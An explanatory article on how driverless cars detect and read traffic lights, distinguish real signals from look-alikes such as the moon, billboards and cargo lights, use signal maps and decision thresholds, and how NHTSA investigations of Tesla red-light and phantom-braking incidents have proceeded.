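# How driverless cars tell traffic lights from look-alikes, and what maps of signal positions add

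## How a driverless car reads a traffic light

Traffic light recognition is the part of a self-driving system that finds the traffic lights ahead of the car, reads what they show and picks out the ones the car has to obey. A signal is a traffic light in service, controlling traffic where it stands. Its signal state is what it shows at a given moment, such as red, yellow, green or a green arrow. Cameras also pick up many look-alikes, which are things such as brake lamps and the moon that resemble a signal in an image but control no traffic where they are. Developers have two main ways to tell signals from look-alikes. They use image-recognition networks that learn from labelled examples, and maps that record where the real signals stand. Many systems combine the two.

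### One approach to a junction

CoCar NextGen is a research car in Karlsruhe, Germany. *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps between its cameras and its brakes. Suppose the car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h, the top urban speed limit in Germany, and will turn right. It has three forward cameras: a telephoto for distant objects, a medium one for the general scene and a wide-angle one for close objects. The software processes images from two cameras at a time. Within 10 metres of the junction, it switches from the telephoto to the wide-angle camera, because European signals stand near the stopping line and can fall outside a narrower view.

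First, a trained network called a detector draws a box around each signal it finds in the image and gives the box a class and a confidence score. For signals visible from afar, the car's first successful detection came at 169.5 metres on average, or about 12 seconds away at 50 km/h. A gentle stop from that speed, at 1 m/s², takes 96 metres, so the car has about five seconds after detection before it needs to start slowing for a red light.

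The next stage is reading the signal's state. The Karlsruhe detector does this in the same pass, since the class it gives each box includes the colour and the pictogram (the arrow or plain disc on the lamp). Other developers use a second network. Rodriguez Hervas explains in *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs* that the chipmaker NVIDIA separates the two jobs so that its engineers can tune how signals are found without affecting how they are read. According to *Traffic Light Perception*, the second network in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, outputs "black", meaning uncertain, if no colour gets a high enough probability.

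A single image is weak evidence, so most designs also use the sequence of images. The Karlsruhe software keeps the last nine readings of each signal, gives less weight to the older and less confident ones, and adopts the state with the greatest total weight. This makes the result more stable but delays it. Processing an image takes 81 milliseconds, and a new colour needs three to five readings to outweigh the old one, which brings the average delay to 184 milliseconds. The car covers about 2.6 metres in that time. The worst delay Polley and colleagues measured was 381 milliseconds, at a junction where a single, poorly visible signal appeared only in the wide-angle image. Apollo also assumes that yellow comes only after green, so it treats any yellow that follows red as red until green appears. German signals contradict this assumption by showing red and yellow together just before green,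 but the rule still works there because the car should wait during that phase.

Then the software has to choose the relevant signal, the one that governs the car's own lane and intended movement. This is hard on roads like the avenue in Vitória, Brazil, where Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues tested their car (*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, 2019). Three lanes there go straight on and two turn left. Each group of lanes has its own signals, and the camera has nearly all of them in view from any lane. A simple rule is to obey the largest and topmost signal in the image, but Polley and colleagues found that it fails in many cases, for example when it picks an overhead signal over a closer one meant for the car's lane. A common alternative is to project signal positions from a map into the image, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous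 Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues, 2025). The Karlsruhe car matches its boxes to mapped positions, and the map also lists which signals work together for each movement. Autoware, another open-source driving system, starts from the map and computes where the signals on the route will appear before any detector runs.

*One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong at this stage without a map. It describes a network trained to take one front-view image and give a colour and a stop-or-go output for each of four movements: straight on, left, right and U-turn. The network wrongly gave "go" in 13.7% of cases where the signals forbade a movement, and "stop" in 4.2% of cases where they allowed it. An older method that matches detected arrows to movements wrongly gave "go" in 30.2% of the forbidden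 cases. These rates are for single images. A working car would smooth the results over time, so its error rates should be lower. Still, a network can detect every signal and its colour correctly but fail to identify which signal applies.

In the last stage, the planner uses the state of the relevant group to set the car's speed. The car stops at the line on red, continues on green, and treats an unknown state as red. On yellow, the Karlsruhe planner calculates whether the car can stop safely before the line. If it can, it brakes; otherwise it drives through. At 50 km/h and 40 metres from the line, stopping would require steady braking at 2.4 m/s², which is firmer than the gentle stop above but manageable. At 10 metres, it would require almost 10 m/s², roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road. Engineers call the range between such clear cases the dilemma zone, and *Runtime Monitoring Approach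 to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (2025) proposes a separate software monitor to check the car's choice there.

Polley and colleagues let the full system drive for 230 minutes in Karlsruhe, and the safety driver never had to overrule it at a traffic light. They also labelled each image from the first ten minutes by hand. Within 120 metres of a junction, the car read the signal correctly 99.33% of the time, and the remaining errors were delays in registering a change of colour. Two brief misreadings occurred further out, where a branch and a post partly hid the signal. The result is strong, but the sample was small and came from one city, and the car had a map of the signals.

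### Why a camera has to read the colour

Driverless cars usually carry lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. Both measure distance well, but neither measures the light a lamp gives off, so a signal returns practically the same echo whether it is showing red or green. Fairfield and Urmson (2011) concluded in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* that the state of a standard traffic light "can only be perceived visually". In their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) still find cameras dominant for signs, signals and road markings, with lidar and radar in a supporting role. Lidar can independently check a camera's detection of a pedestrian or a parked lorry, but it cannot check the colour of a lamp. A second camera may help with that.

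A junction can also broadcast the current state of its signals to approaching cars by radio, a form of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The car then doesn't need to interpret an image, so a picture of a traffic light on a billboard can't mislead it. But every junction needs a transmitter and every car a receiver, and a car still needs a camera to cross junctions that have no transmitter. Polley and colleagues describe the deployment so far as sparse. Their own car uses the broadcasts where they exist, although the team ignored them for the labelled test.

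### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The same recognition software can be used for driver assistance or driverless operation. In driver assistance, the system may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person at the wheel must supervise it and correct its mistakes. In driverless operation, nobody supervises, so the car acts on the software's reading of the signal with no driver to correct it.

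The industry usually describes driving automation using the numbered levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", while systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task. At Level 3 the person may look away but has to take over on request, so cars are driverless in the plain sense only from Level 4.

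Marketing names are a poor guide to whether a car needs a human driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and the person behind the wheel remains responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla also runs a taxi service in Austin, Texas, and Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that its cars appeared by August 2026 to be driving without supervision. Waymo, Google's sister company, operates driverless taxis on a far larger scale. In October 2026 it added parts of Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area to its service within a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

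Regulators make much the same distinction. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for systems that handle all driving tasks. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation on 28 July, and it will be adopted only if it gets through a six-month period for objections.

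### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two directions. A false detection is a report of a signal where there is none, also known as a false positive. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real signal that the detector fails to report. Two fractions summarise them:

precision = real signals reported / everything reported

recall = real signals reported / all real signals present

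Engineers can trade one for the other by changing the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. This table uses invented counts for a set of images that contains 100 real signals.

| Confidence threshold | Real signals reported | False detections | Missed detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 60 | 10 | 90/150 = 60% | 90/100 = 90% |
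| High | 72 | 8 | 28 | 72/80 = 90% | 72/100 = 72% |

The high threshold removes most of the false detections but also loses 18 real signals. Which row is better depends on what the rest of the system can do about each kind of mistake.

On Possatti and colleagues' images from Vitória, raising the detection threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increased precision from 61% to 70% but cut recall from 62% to 57%. They preferred the lower threshold because they expected their map to filter out the extra boxes. It also helped the car react earlier. On one run, the first correct reading came 84 metres from the signal with the lower threshold and 59 metres away with the higher one.

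A network's precision and recall can change a great deal from one set of images to another. At the 0.2 threshold, the same network reached 81% precision and 91% recall on pictures from German cities. It may have done better there than in Vitória partly because its training included other pictures from the same German collection and none from Vitória. But that can't be the whole explanation, because its training also included pictures from a Californian collection, on which it did hardly better than in Vitória.

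### How small a signal looks

Possatti and colleagues put many of their misses down to distance: their detector handled small signals badly. How small a signal gets follows from the geometry of the camera:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. Their camera covers 66 degrees from side to side, and they scaled its images to a width of 640 pixels, so the focal length is 320 / tan 33°, or about 493 pixels. A lamp 0.3 metres across, at a distance of 100 metres, then spans

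493 × 0.3 / 100 ≈ 1.5 pixels.

The lamp spans about 7 pixels at 20 metres, 3 at 50 metres and 1.5 at 100 metres. A pixel and a half can show a colour, but hardly an arrow. Such small sizes also make detections hard to score. Possatti and colleagues counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. If both boxes are 2 pixels wide and one is a pixel to the side, the overlap is only a third of that area, and a signal the network found is scored as a miss.

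A distant lamp covers more pixels if the camera has a higher resolution or a narrower view. The medium camera in Karlsruhe covers 61 degrees with 1,920 pixels, giving it a focal length of about 1,630 pixels. The same lamp would be nearly 5 pixels wide at 100 metres and just under 4 at 130 metres. This is consistent with what Polley and colleagues found: their annotators could first make out a signal's state in that camera's images at about 130 metres, when the signal was 2 to 4 pixels wide. The telephoto camera roughly doubles the size again, but its view is only 31 degrees wide, so a car needs several cameras. Apollo's software picks the longest lens that still has all the expected signals in view.

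A lamp's size in the camera image depends on the ratio of its real size to its distance, so a 0.1-metre lamp 33 metres away covers about as many pixels as a 0.3-metre lamp at 100 metres. Unless the car has a separate source for the distance, it can't use apparent size to tell a small look-alike nearby from a full-sized signal further away.

A prior map records in advance where signals stand, which way they face and which lanes they control. The car finds its exact position and heading on that map, a step called localisation. It can then calculate the distance to each recorded signal and use the projection rule to predict where in the image the signal should appear and at what size.

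## What counts as a look-alike

Function and place, rather than appearance, separate a traffic signal from a look-alike. A traffic light that is a signal at a junction would be a look-alike in a warehouse, where it directs no traffic. Because position is part of what makes a traffic light a signal, a map can list signals by position.

Traffic engineers also define traffic signals by their function. The US Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD* (2023), the national manual on traffic control devices, covers signs, signals and markings whose main purpose is to regulate, warn or guide road users. It defines a highway traffic signal as a power-operated device that warns traffic or directs it to take some specific action, according to Roundabout Tech's *Definitions, Acronyms, and Abbreviations Used in This Manual* (2026), which reproduces the wording with Colorado's amendments. Neither definition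 requires a particular colour or shape. The manual also lists driving automation systems among the users of these devices, so a signal officially directs a driverless car just as it directs a person.

California law goes by appearance instead. *Vehicle Code section 21465*, in wording that dates from 1967, forbids anyone to display in view of a highway a sign or device that imitates or resembles an official one. Read literally, that covers a stop sign on a billboard. But the law covers only things that somebody puts up, and it was written with human drivers in mind, who would not be fooled by some of the objects that have fooled cars.

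### Hard cases

In June 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 was driving at more than 80 mph on a highway when the car's display began to show a stream of traffic lights coming from the truck ahead. The truck was carrying traffic lights, all switched off, according to a later post by the owner, reported in Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021). The trail probably appeared because the software treated each detection as a light fixed to the road and then kept finding more lights further along. The car did not brake hard. *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the event to 2 June and lists two reports, but both are based on the owner's videos.

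The software was right that there were traffic lights in front of the car, but every detection was false if judged by function. Function is the relevant test because the planner has to decide whether the car should stop. Intended purpose is not enough to make a light a signal. The lights on the truck were built to direct traffic and may have been doing so a few weeks later, but during transport they were out of service and could not control anything. A signal can still be on wheels. Portable lights at roadworks often stand on trailers, and they become signals when the crew parks them and switches them on.

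The low moon is the opposite case, with no signal equipment involved. On 23 July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video from a highway in which the car's display repeatedly showed a yellow light ahead. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reprints the post, in which the owner wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". The moon was low and unusually yellow that night, and a second owner replied with a video of the same mistake, as Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reported.

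The videos are good evidence that the software mistook the moon for a signal, but the claim that the car slowed down rests on the owner's word. The speed on the screen doesn't appear to change, and when asked about this, the owner said the slowdown was noticeable but not firm, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. The AI Incident Database lists the original post, the Business Insider article and a CNN road test, but no log from the car.

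Press reports call the system Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. The function involved was Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a beta feature that Tesla released in early 2020 and that owners had to switch on. The manual's section on this feature warns that it tries to stop at all traffic lights and may stop even at green ones. The car might therefore have slowed no matter what colour the software assigned to the moon.

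The projection rule shows why the moon's size gave nothing away. The moon is about 3,474 km across and 384,400 km away, a ratio of 0.009. A 0.3-metre lamp has the same ratio of size to distance at

0.3 / 0.009 ≈ 33 metres.

In the Vitória camera, the moon and a traffic lamp 33 metres away would each be about 4.5 pixels wide. A car travelling at 100 km/h would reach the lamp in just over a second, and the lamp would grow in the image all the way, whereas the moon stays the same size for the whole drive. The sun looks almost the same size as the moon, and Business Insider adds that owners have reported cars mistaking the sun for a red light.

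A stranger example is Pierre Vivant's eight-metre sculpture on a roundabout in east London, made in 1998 from 75 sets of traffic lights that change colour under computer control. The lights are real, lit, upright and beside a road, and some drivers at first mistook them for working signals. But they control no traffic, so all 75 sets count as look-alikes, even if a detector finds every one and reads its colour correctly.

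Small official lamps at junctions can pose the same problem. The Federal Highway Administration's manual expressly excludes the indicator lights that help police catch drivers who run a red light. A public agency permits these lights, and they may shine a few metres from a real signal, but they are not instructions to road users.

A junction where a police officer has taken over is the most awkward case for the definition. The signals may still be changing colour, but drivers have to follow the officer. Under a strict reading of the definition, those signals stop being signals until the officer leaves, though their lamps and position haven't changed. It is more natural to say that they are still signals but the officer has overruled them. Either way, the car must not obey them, and its camera has to pick up the reason from something other than the lamps. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its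 robotaxis, through a software update, partly because of how they handled manually controlled junctions, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

An unlikely object can also count as real because of its function. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes tests in which a BMW recognised stop signs on fixed mounts but missed one held by a school crossing guard. In almost half the attempts, it also mistook the guard for a small stationary vehicle. A sign in a guard's hand controls traffic where it is, so this was a missed detection of a real sign. A rule that signs must stand on posts would exclude some look-alikes, but it would also exclude this sign.

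### Pictures, lettering and lamps

Other look-alikes resemble a signal in shape, in light or in both. The closest in shape is the "signal ahead" warning sign, which pictures a traffic light as three coloured discs in a column. It is a real traffic control device and usually stands before a real signal, so its surroundings also suit a signal. But the sign only warns drivers of a signal further on, and a car that stopped at the sign would stop in the wrong place.

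Lettering can resemble a traffic light by accident. In October 2020 a Model 3 running Autopilot faced two tall flags at a Coop service station. The name ran down each flag in bold red and orange, so the round letters formed a column of coloured discs. Schrader (2020) reports in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* that the traffic lights shown on the car's display flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the cloth. Schrader mentions no braking. The evidence is one owner's video on Reddit. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*, dates the event to 22 October and lists a single press report. The video does show the display and the flags together, so a viewer can match the flicker to the wind.

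Brake lamps are red, bright and directly in the car's path, but they lack a traffic light's housing. Queues at junctions put more of them in the image. A lit billboard can match both the light and the shape of a signal, since it can show a photograph of one at any size. Reflections are harder to classify, because a shop window may mirror the shape and current colour of a working signal. The reflection still counts as a look-alike, because it controls no traffic where it appears.

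### Real signals that the car gets wrong

*Vision for Looking at Traffic Lights* (Jensen, Philipsen and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the research, lists brake lights, reflections, billboards and pedestrian crossing lights as sources of false positives. Pedestrian lights belong in a separate category because they are working signals at that spot, but for pedestrians rather than drivers. The table separates the errors by what is actually in front of the camera.

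| In front of the camera | Software's report | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Brake lamp, moon, lettering, lights carried as cargo | A signal | False detection of a look-alike |
| Signal for pedestrians, another lane or the next junction | A signal for this car | Wrong relevant signal |
| The relevant signal, showing red | Green | Misread state |
| Picture of a stop sign on a billboard | A stop sign | False detection of a sign |

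Jensen and colleagues remark that even a human can find it hard to pick the relevant signal, and they show a street where three successive junctions are in view, one of them with separate lights for its turning lanes. *TLD-READY* (2024) treats relevance as a separate task, which developers often neglect. Some collections of training images record relevance. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)*, for example, labels each traffic light with its relevance and the direction it faces. Such labels let researchers distinguish a network that detected a real signal meant for other traffic from one that mistook a shop sign for a signal. If every signal is labelled only "traffic light", detecting one meant for other traffic counts as a success.

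The causes are different when a car finds a real traffic light but misreads its state. Jensen and colleagues mention haze and stray light that shift a lamp's colour, overexposed images, and dirty or broken lamps. LED lamps also flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture one while it is dark and record a signal with no lamp lit. Rejecting look-alikes more strictly would not prevent these errors.

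Confusing red with green may be fairly rare compared with other failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the errors of the detector it examines were generally missed traffic lights, and were far more common at long range. One error occurred when a lorry passed in front of a red light. The paper suggests a separate limit on how often a system mistakes red for green, because an overall accuracy figure would hide that rate.

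### Look-alikes of stop signs

In two of the best-known Tesla incidents, the car reported a stop sign. The object again controlled no traffic, but recognizing stop signs is a different task from recognizing traffic lights. A stop sign's message never changes, so a car that accepts a false one doesn't wait for a green light.

A video of the earlier case shows a car on a 40-mph road starting to slow for a roadside Burger King sign. It appears to date from 10 May 2020, a few weeks after Tesla launched the feature. Business Insider reports that the car then carried on, but the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, reports that it stopped. The driver's commentary fits Business Insider's version better. An earlier Business Insider article quotes the driver as saying that the car repeatedly announced it was stopping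 "and then it figures it out". Tesla fixed the fault in a later software update.

The billboard case is stronger evidence than the moon and flag videos, which mainly show a display, because the car's response was filmed. In April 2021 another owner wrote that a Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign, and that it took a few drives to notice a billboard there with a large picture of one. A follow-up video shows the car, with Autopilot on, going from 35 mph to a full stop in the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. The braking happened at the same spot on several drives, so a chance fault is unlikely. However, the evidence comes from one owner, with no data from Tesla.

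Systems that read speed-limit signs also encounter look-alikes. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* gives the example of speed-limit stickers on the back of a lorry's trailer, which may state the lorry's own limit but do not apply to the car behind.

### Deliberate look-alikes

Nobody designed the moon or the Coop flag to deceive a car, but the definition would also apply to an object designed to do so, because it depends on what an object controls, not why it is there. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) studied such objects using the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial unit with a windscreen camera and a small display. The unit warns the driver but cannot brake or steer.

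Nassi and colleagues first tested whether the unit used a sign's colour. On a closed road, they drove towards a screen at about 25 km/h while a projector showed traffic signs, some in their true colours and some in colours that no real sign has. The unit accepted all of them. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, where a real sign would not be placed. They concluded that the unit classified signs by shape, without using colour or surroundings.

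In a closed car park, they then followed a car carrying a printed advertisement that they had altered in a way people would not notice. The unit reported a speed limit from the advertisement. It also reported a different limit from an unaltered part, so the original advertisement already contained a look-alike by accident.

Nassi and colleagues tested road signs, not traffic lights, using one model of warning unit and a few staged demonstrations. Their result on colour probably applies only partly to traffic lights, because a system can find a signal by its shape alone but needs colour to read its state. Their result on surroundings is more relevant, because the billboard and the truck exposed the same weakness in a different manufacturer's cars, which accepted objects that looked right despite their setting.

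### How often cars make these mistakes

No one appears to have published a count of signs mistaken for signals. Jensen and colleagues name the usual sources of false positives but don't say how many each one causes. Researchers normally report a single precision figure, in which brake lamps, billboards and badly placed bounding boxes all count alike as false positives.

Labelling can also remove doubtful cases from a test. An early benchmark uses a drive of almost nine minutes through Paris, with 9,168 hand-made labels. *Traffic Lights Recognition (TLR) public benchmarks* reports that the labellers marked 449 of them, about 5%, as "ambiguous". They could do so if, for example, the object was a reflection resembling a traffic light, or a light that did not face the car. A detection in one of those places counts neither for nor against the software. This is fair to the developers, since even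 the labellers were unsure, but a false-positive rate from this benchmark leaves out some of the most convincing look-alikes.

Owners' videos can prove that a certain error is possible, and a series from one place can show that it repeats. They can't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the signs, lamps and moonlit drives that caused no trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 cars each pass 100 signs and lamps a day and that the software mistakes one in a million of them for a traffic signal. The fleet then makes ten mistakes a day, or 3,650 a year. At a rate a hundred times higher, it makes 365,000 a year. A handful of videos would fit either total, because nobody knows what share of mistakes owners notice, film and post.

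Which cases become famous depends largely on chance. The Burger King video had just over 1,000 views after six weeks, when the company used it in an advertisement. The number of reports in an incident database has the same weakness, because it measures press interest in one event. Tesla's prominence in these stories is also hard to interpret, because its cars show the traffic lights they detect on a screen, where the driver can film a mistake even if the car does not act on it. A system without such a display could make the same mistake and leave nothing to post.

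## Which mistakes are dangerous

The danger of a mistake depends on what the car does next and who is nearby. If a car mistakenly detects a green light on an open road with no signal, it carries on as it would have anyway. If it makes the same mistake at a junction where its own signal is red, it may drive into crossing traffic.

| What applies to the car | Software's report | What the car does | Main danger |
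|---|---|---|---|
| Green signal, or no signal | Red or yellow | Brakes | A car behind hits it |
| Red signal | No signal | Drives on, unless it expects a signal there | Collision with cross traffic or a pedestrian |
| Red signal | Green | Enters the junction | Collision with cross traffic or a pedestrian |
| No signal | Green | Carries on | Usually none |

A car makes what engineers call a phantom stop when it brakes for a signal or sign that does not exist or does not apply to it. The danger depends heavily on how hard the car brakes and how closely others are following. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second (about 14 metres) apart, and the first brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first while going about 32 km/h faster. With a two-second gap, it would stop in time.

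The danger of a missed red light depends on what the car does by default when it detects no signal. A car with a map showing a signal at the junction can treat "nothing detected" as red and stop, which is the basis of the claim that cars with signal maps fail safely. Without the map, the software can't distinguish a junction with a missed signal from one with no signal.

A false green is the worst error because it gives the car a reason to go. Drivers on the cross street also have a green light and may not slow down, and they would hit the side of the car, which has little structure to absorb the blow. A look-alike rarely causes this error alone. Mistaking a look-alike for a signal is enough to cause a false red, but for a green shop sign to send a car through a red light, the software must also miss the real signal or decide that the sign is the one to obey.

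### How sure the car should be before it goes

The difference in cost leads to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the relevant signal is green, given everything the car has seen. Let A be the cost of entering on red and B the cost of stopping on green. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then

expected cost of going = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of stopping = p × B

Going is the better choice when (1 − p) × A is less than p × B, which rearranges to

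p > A / (A + B).

If going when the light isn't green and stopping when it is were equally bad mistakes, the car should go whenever green was more likely than not. If wrongly going is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly stopping, the probability of green must exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Each further factor of ten adds roughly another nine, so a ratio of 10,000 to one requires a probability of about 0.9999.

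A and B are averages over all possible outcomes, since most needless stops and many entries on red end without a crash. Some invented figures show how A could be 1,000 times B. Suppose one entry on red in 50 causes a crash, one needless stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end crash, and the crash on red is five times as harmful. If the harm of a rear-end crash is 1, A is 5/50, or 0.1, and B is 1/10,000, or 0.0001.

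A single image seldom gives that much certainty. Zou and colleagues' network is about seven times as likely to output "go" when the signals allow a movement as when they forbid it (95.8% against 13.7%). If p starts at 0.5, one "go" raises it to 7/8, or 0.875. Four in a row would raise it to about 0.9996 if the errors in successive images were independent, but they usually aren't. Low sun spoils every image on the approach, and a network that has picked the wrong lane's signal will probably pick it again in the next image.

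Developers also can't simply use the detector's confidence score as p. A network may give scores of 0.99 to boxes that are wrong one time in ten, so developers have to check the scores against labelled images before using them in a rule like this.

The next table applies the rule to a designer's choice of how much evidence of green to require. The counts are invented and assume 100,000 approaches to a green light and 100,000 to a red one. The last two columns give the total harm, expressed as an equivalent number of needless stops.

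| Evidence demanded | Needless stops | Entries on red | Total if A = 1,000 × B | Total if A = 10,000 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 100 | 20 | 20,100 | 200,100 |
| Much | 1,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Very much | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Going from the first row to the second adds 900 stops and prevents 18 entries on red, or 50 extra stops per entry prevented. At a ratio of 1,000, that trade is well worth making, and a designer should accept a car that misses ten times as many green lights. The last step adds 3,500 stops for each entry it prevents, which is worthwhile only at the higher ratio. Overall accuracy would wrongly favor the first row, which has by far the fewest total errors.

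The rule treats stopping and going as the only options and B as fixed. On a real approach, the car can also wait for more images, and at first waiting has no downside. The Karlsruhe car can wait about five seconds before it must begin a gentle stop. As it gets closer, it has to brake harder to stop, so B rises. If the chance of being hit from behind rose to one in 100, the ratio in the earlier example would fall from 1,000 to 10, and the car should go at any p above 0.91. A car that is still unsure at that point has no good option, so most of the safety has to come from deciding earlier.

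At a ratio of 1,000, the rule means that the car should stop if the probability that a red signal applies to it is more than about 0.001. Read literally, this means braking for an orange disc that the software considers 99% likely to be the moon. The rule that makes the car cautious about red lights therefore also causes phantom stops for look-alikes. Raising the probability required for a stop would reduce phantom stops, but the car would also miss more real red lights.

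Knowing more about the place avoids this trade-off. Suppose a camera image of a patch of light is 100 times more likely if the patch is a red signal than if it is something else. On a street where one patch of light in 1,000 is a red signal, the probability that this one is real is about 9%, and the car should stop. On a motorway where only one in a million is, the same image gives a probability of about 0.01%, and the car should keep going.

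### The investigation of Teslas at red lights

The largest official inquiry into such errors concerns driver assistance. On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by Teslas running Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, puts the number of cars with the software at about 2.88 million and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

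Those totals cover cars that allegedly ran red lights, entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic, went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from straight-only lanes. NHTSA counts 18 complaints and one media report about red lights. The people involved said that the car did not stop fully, did not stay stopped until the light changed, or did not detect and display the correct signal state. Tesla also filed six crash reports, as required by a standing federal order. In each crash, a Tesla with the system running entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes caused injuries.

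In at least some of the six, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven in. A missed signal would not explain this well, since something made the car stop. More likely, the software later misread the signal's state, followed a signal meant for another lane, or read the signal correctly but made a bad decision, though the summary doesn't say which.

Several incidents took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transportation authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. As with the stop-sign billboard, the repetition makes a random fault unlikely. The cause could be the position of the signals, the shape of the junction or wrong information about it. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but doesn't specify in its summary what Tesla changed.

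Because a person must supervise the system, NHTSA is also investigating whether drivers get a fair chance to step in. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. Drivers may have little time to react. Suppose a car pulls away from the stopping line at 2 m/s² and the first crossing lane begins 5 metres ahead. A driver who brakes firmly after 1.5 seconds stops the car after about 3 metres. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds brakes only after entering the crossing lane. Even a driver who is awake and off the phone could react that late, because a car that has just stopped correctly at a red light gives its driver some reason to relax.

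By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla, the case had grown to 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 crash reports. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) includes Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, the feature that mistook the moon for a yellow light, in its definition of the system under investigation. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain what map data and sensors each contribute to the car's driving, and how the system handles conflicts between the two. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that shows how the software classified the signals and their states, whether those classifications were correct, and whether the software's perception disagreed with the map. For every incident, Tesla must also identify the version of the map data the car had for that location.

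The regulator's question about conflicts between the camera and the map matters because either way of resolving them can go wrong. If the camera detects no signal where the map shows one, a car that relies on the camera may run a red light, while a car that relies on the map may stop for a signal that workers recently removed. The letter does not establish that a map error caused any of the crashes.

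Neither document lists look-alikes as a cause. NHTSA describes cars that failed to obey or correctly display real signals, and never mentions a car mistaking a sign, billboard, brake lamp or the moon for a signal. A look-alike could have caused one of these incidents, for instance if a car accepted a green light meant for other traffic, but the public record contains no evidence of this. The investigation shows how harmful errors at red lights can be, but provides very little information about how often look-alikes cause them.

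The opening summary doesn't give an error rate either. It gives the number of cars with the software installed, 2.88 million, but not the distance they drove with it running. NHTSA has asked Tesla for that mileage by month.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA has extended the deadline for parts of them several times. In January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, gave the company until 13 April to submit its own analyses of the problem and a list of its software changes. In a second memo with the same title, dated 20 March, NHTSA moved the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April. Those timelines are the records most likely to show whether a look-alike was involved.

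The March memo appears to be the latest public document in the case. As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the investigation, upgraded it or sought a recall, so it is probably still at the preliminary stage. News reports can confuse it with another Full Self-Driving investigation, which concerns poor visibility and covers 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA upgraded that one in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek described the red-light case that month as a separate, parallel investigation.

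### Official findings on phantom braking

NHTSA has also investigated the opposite error, sudden braking with nothing in the way. In February 2022, after complaints from owners, it opened a case on 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), counts 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or about one for every 27 cars. None involved a crash or an injury.

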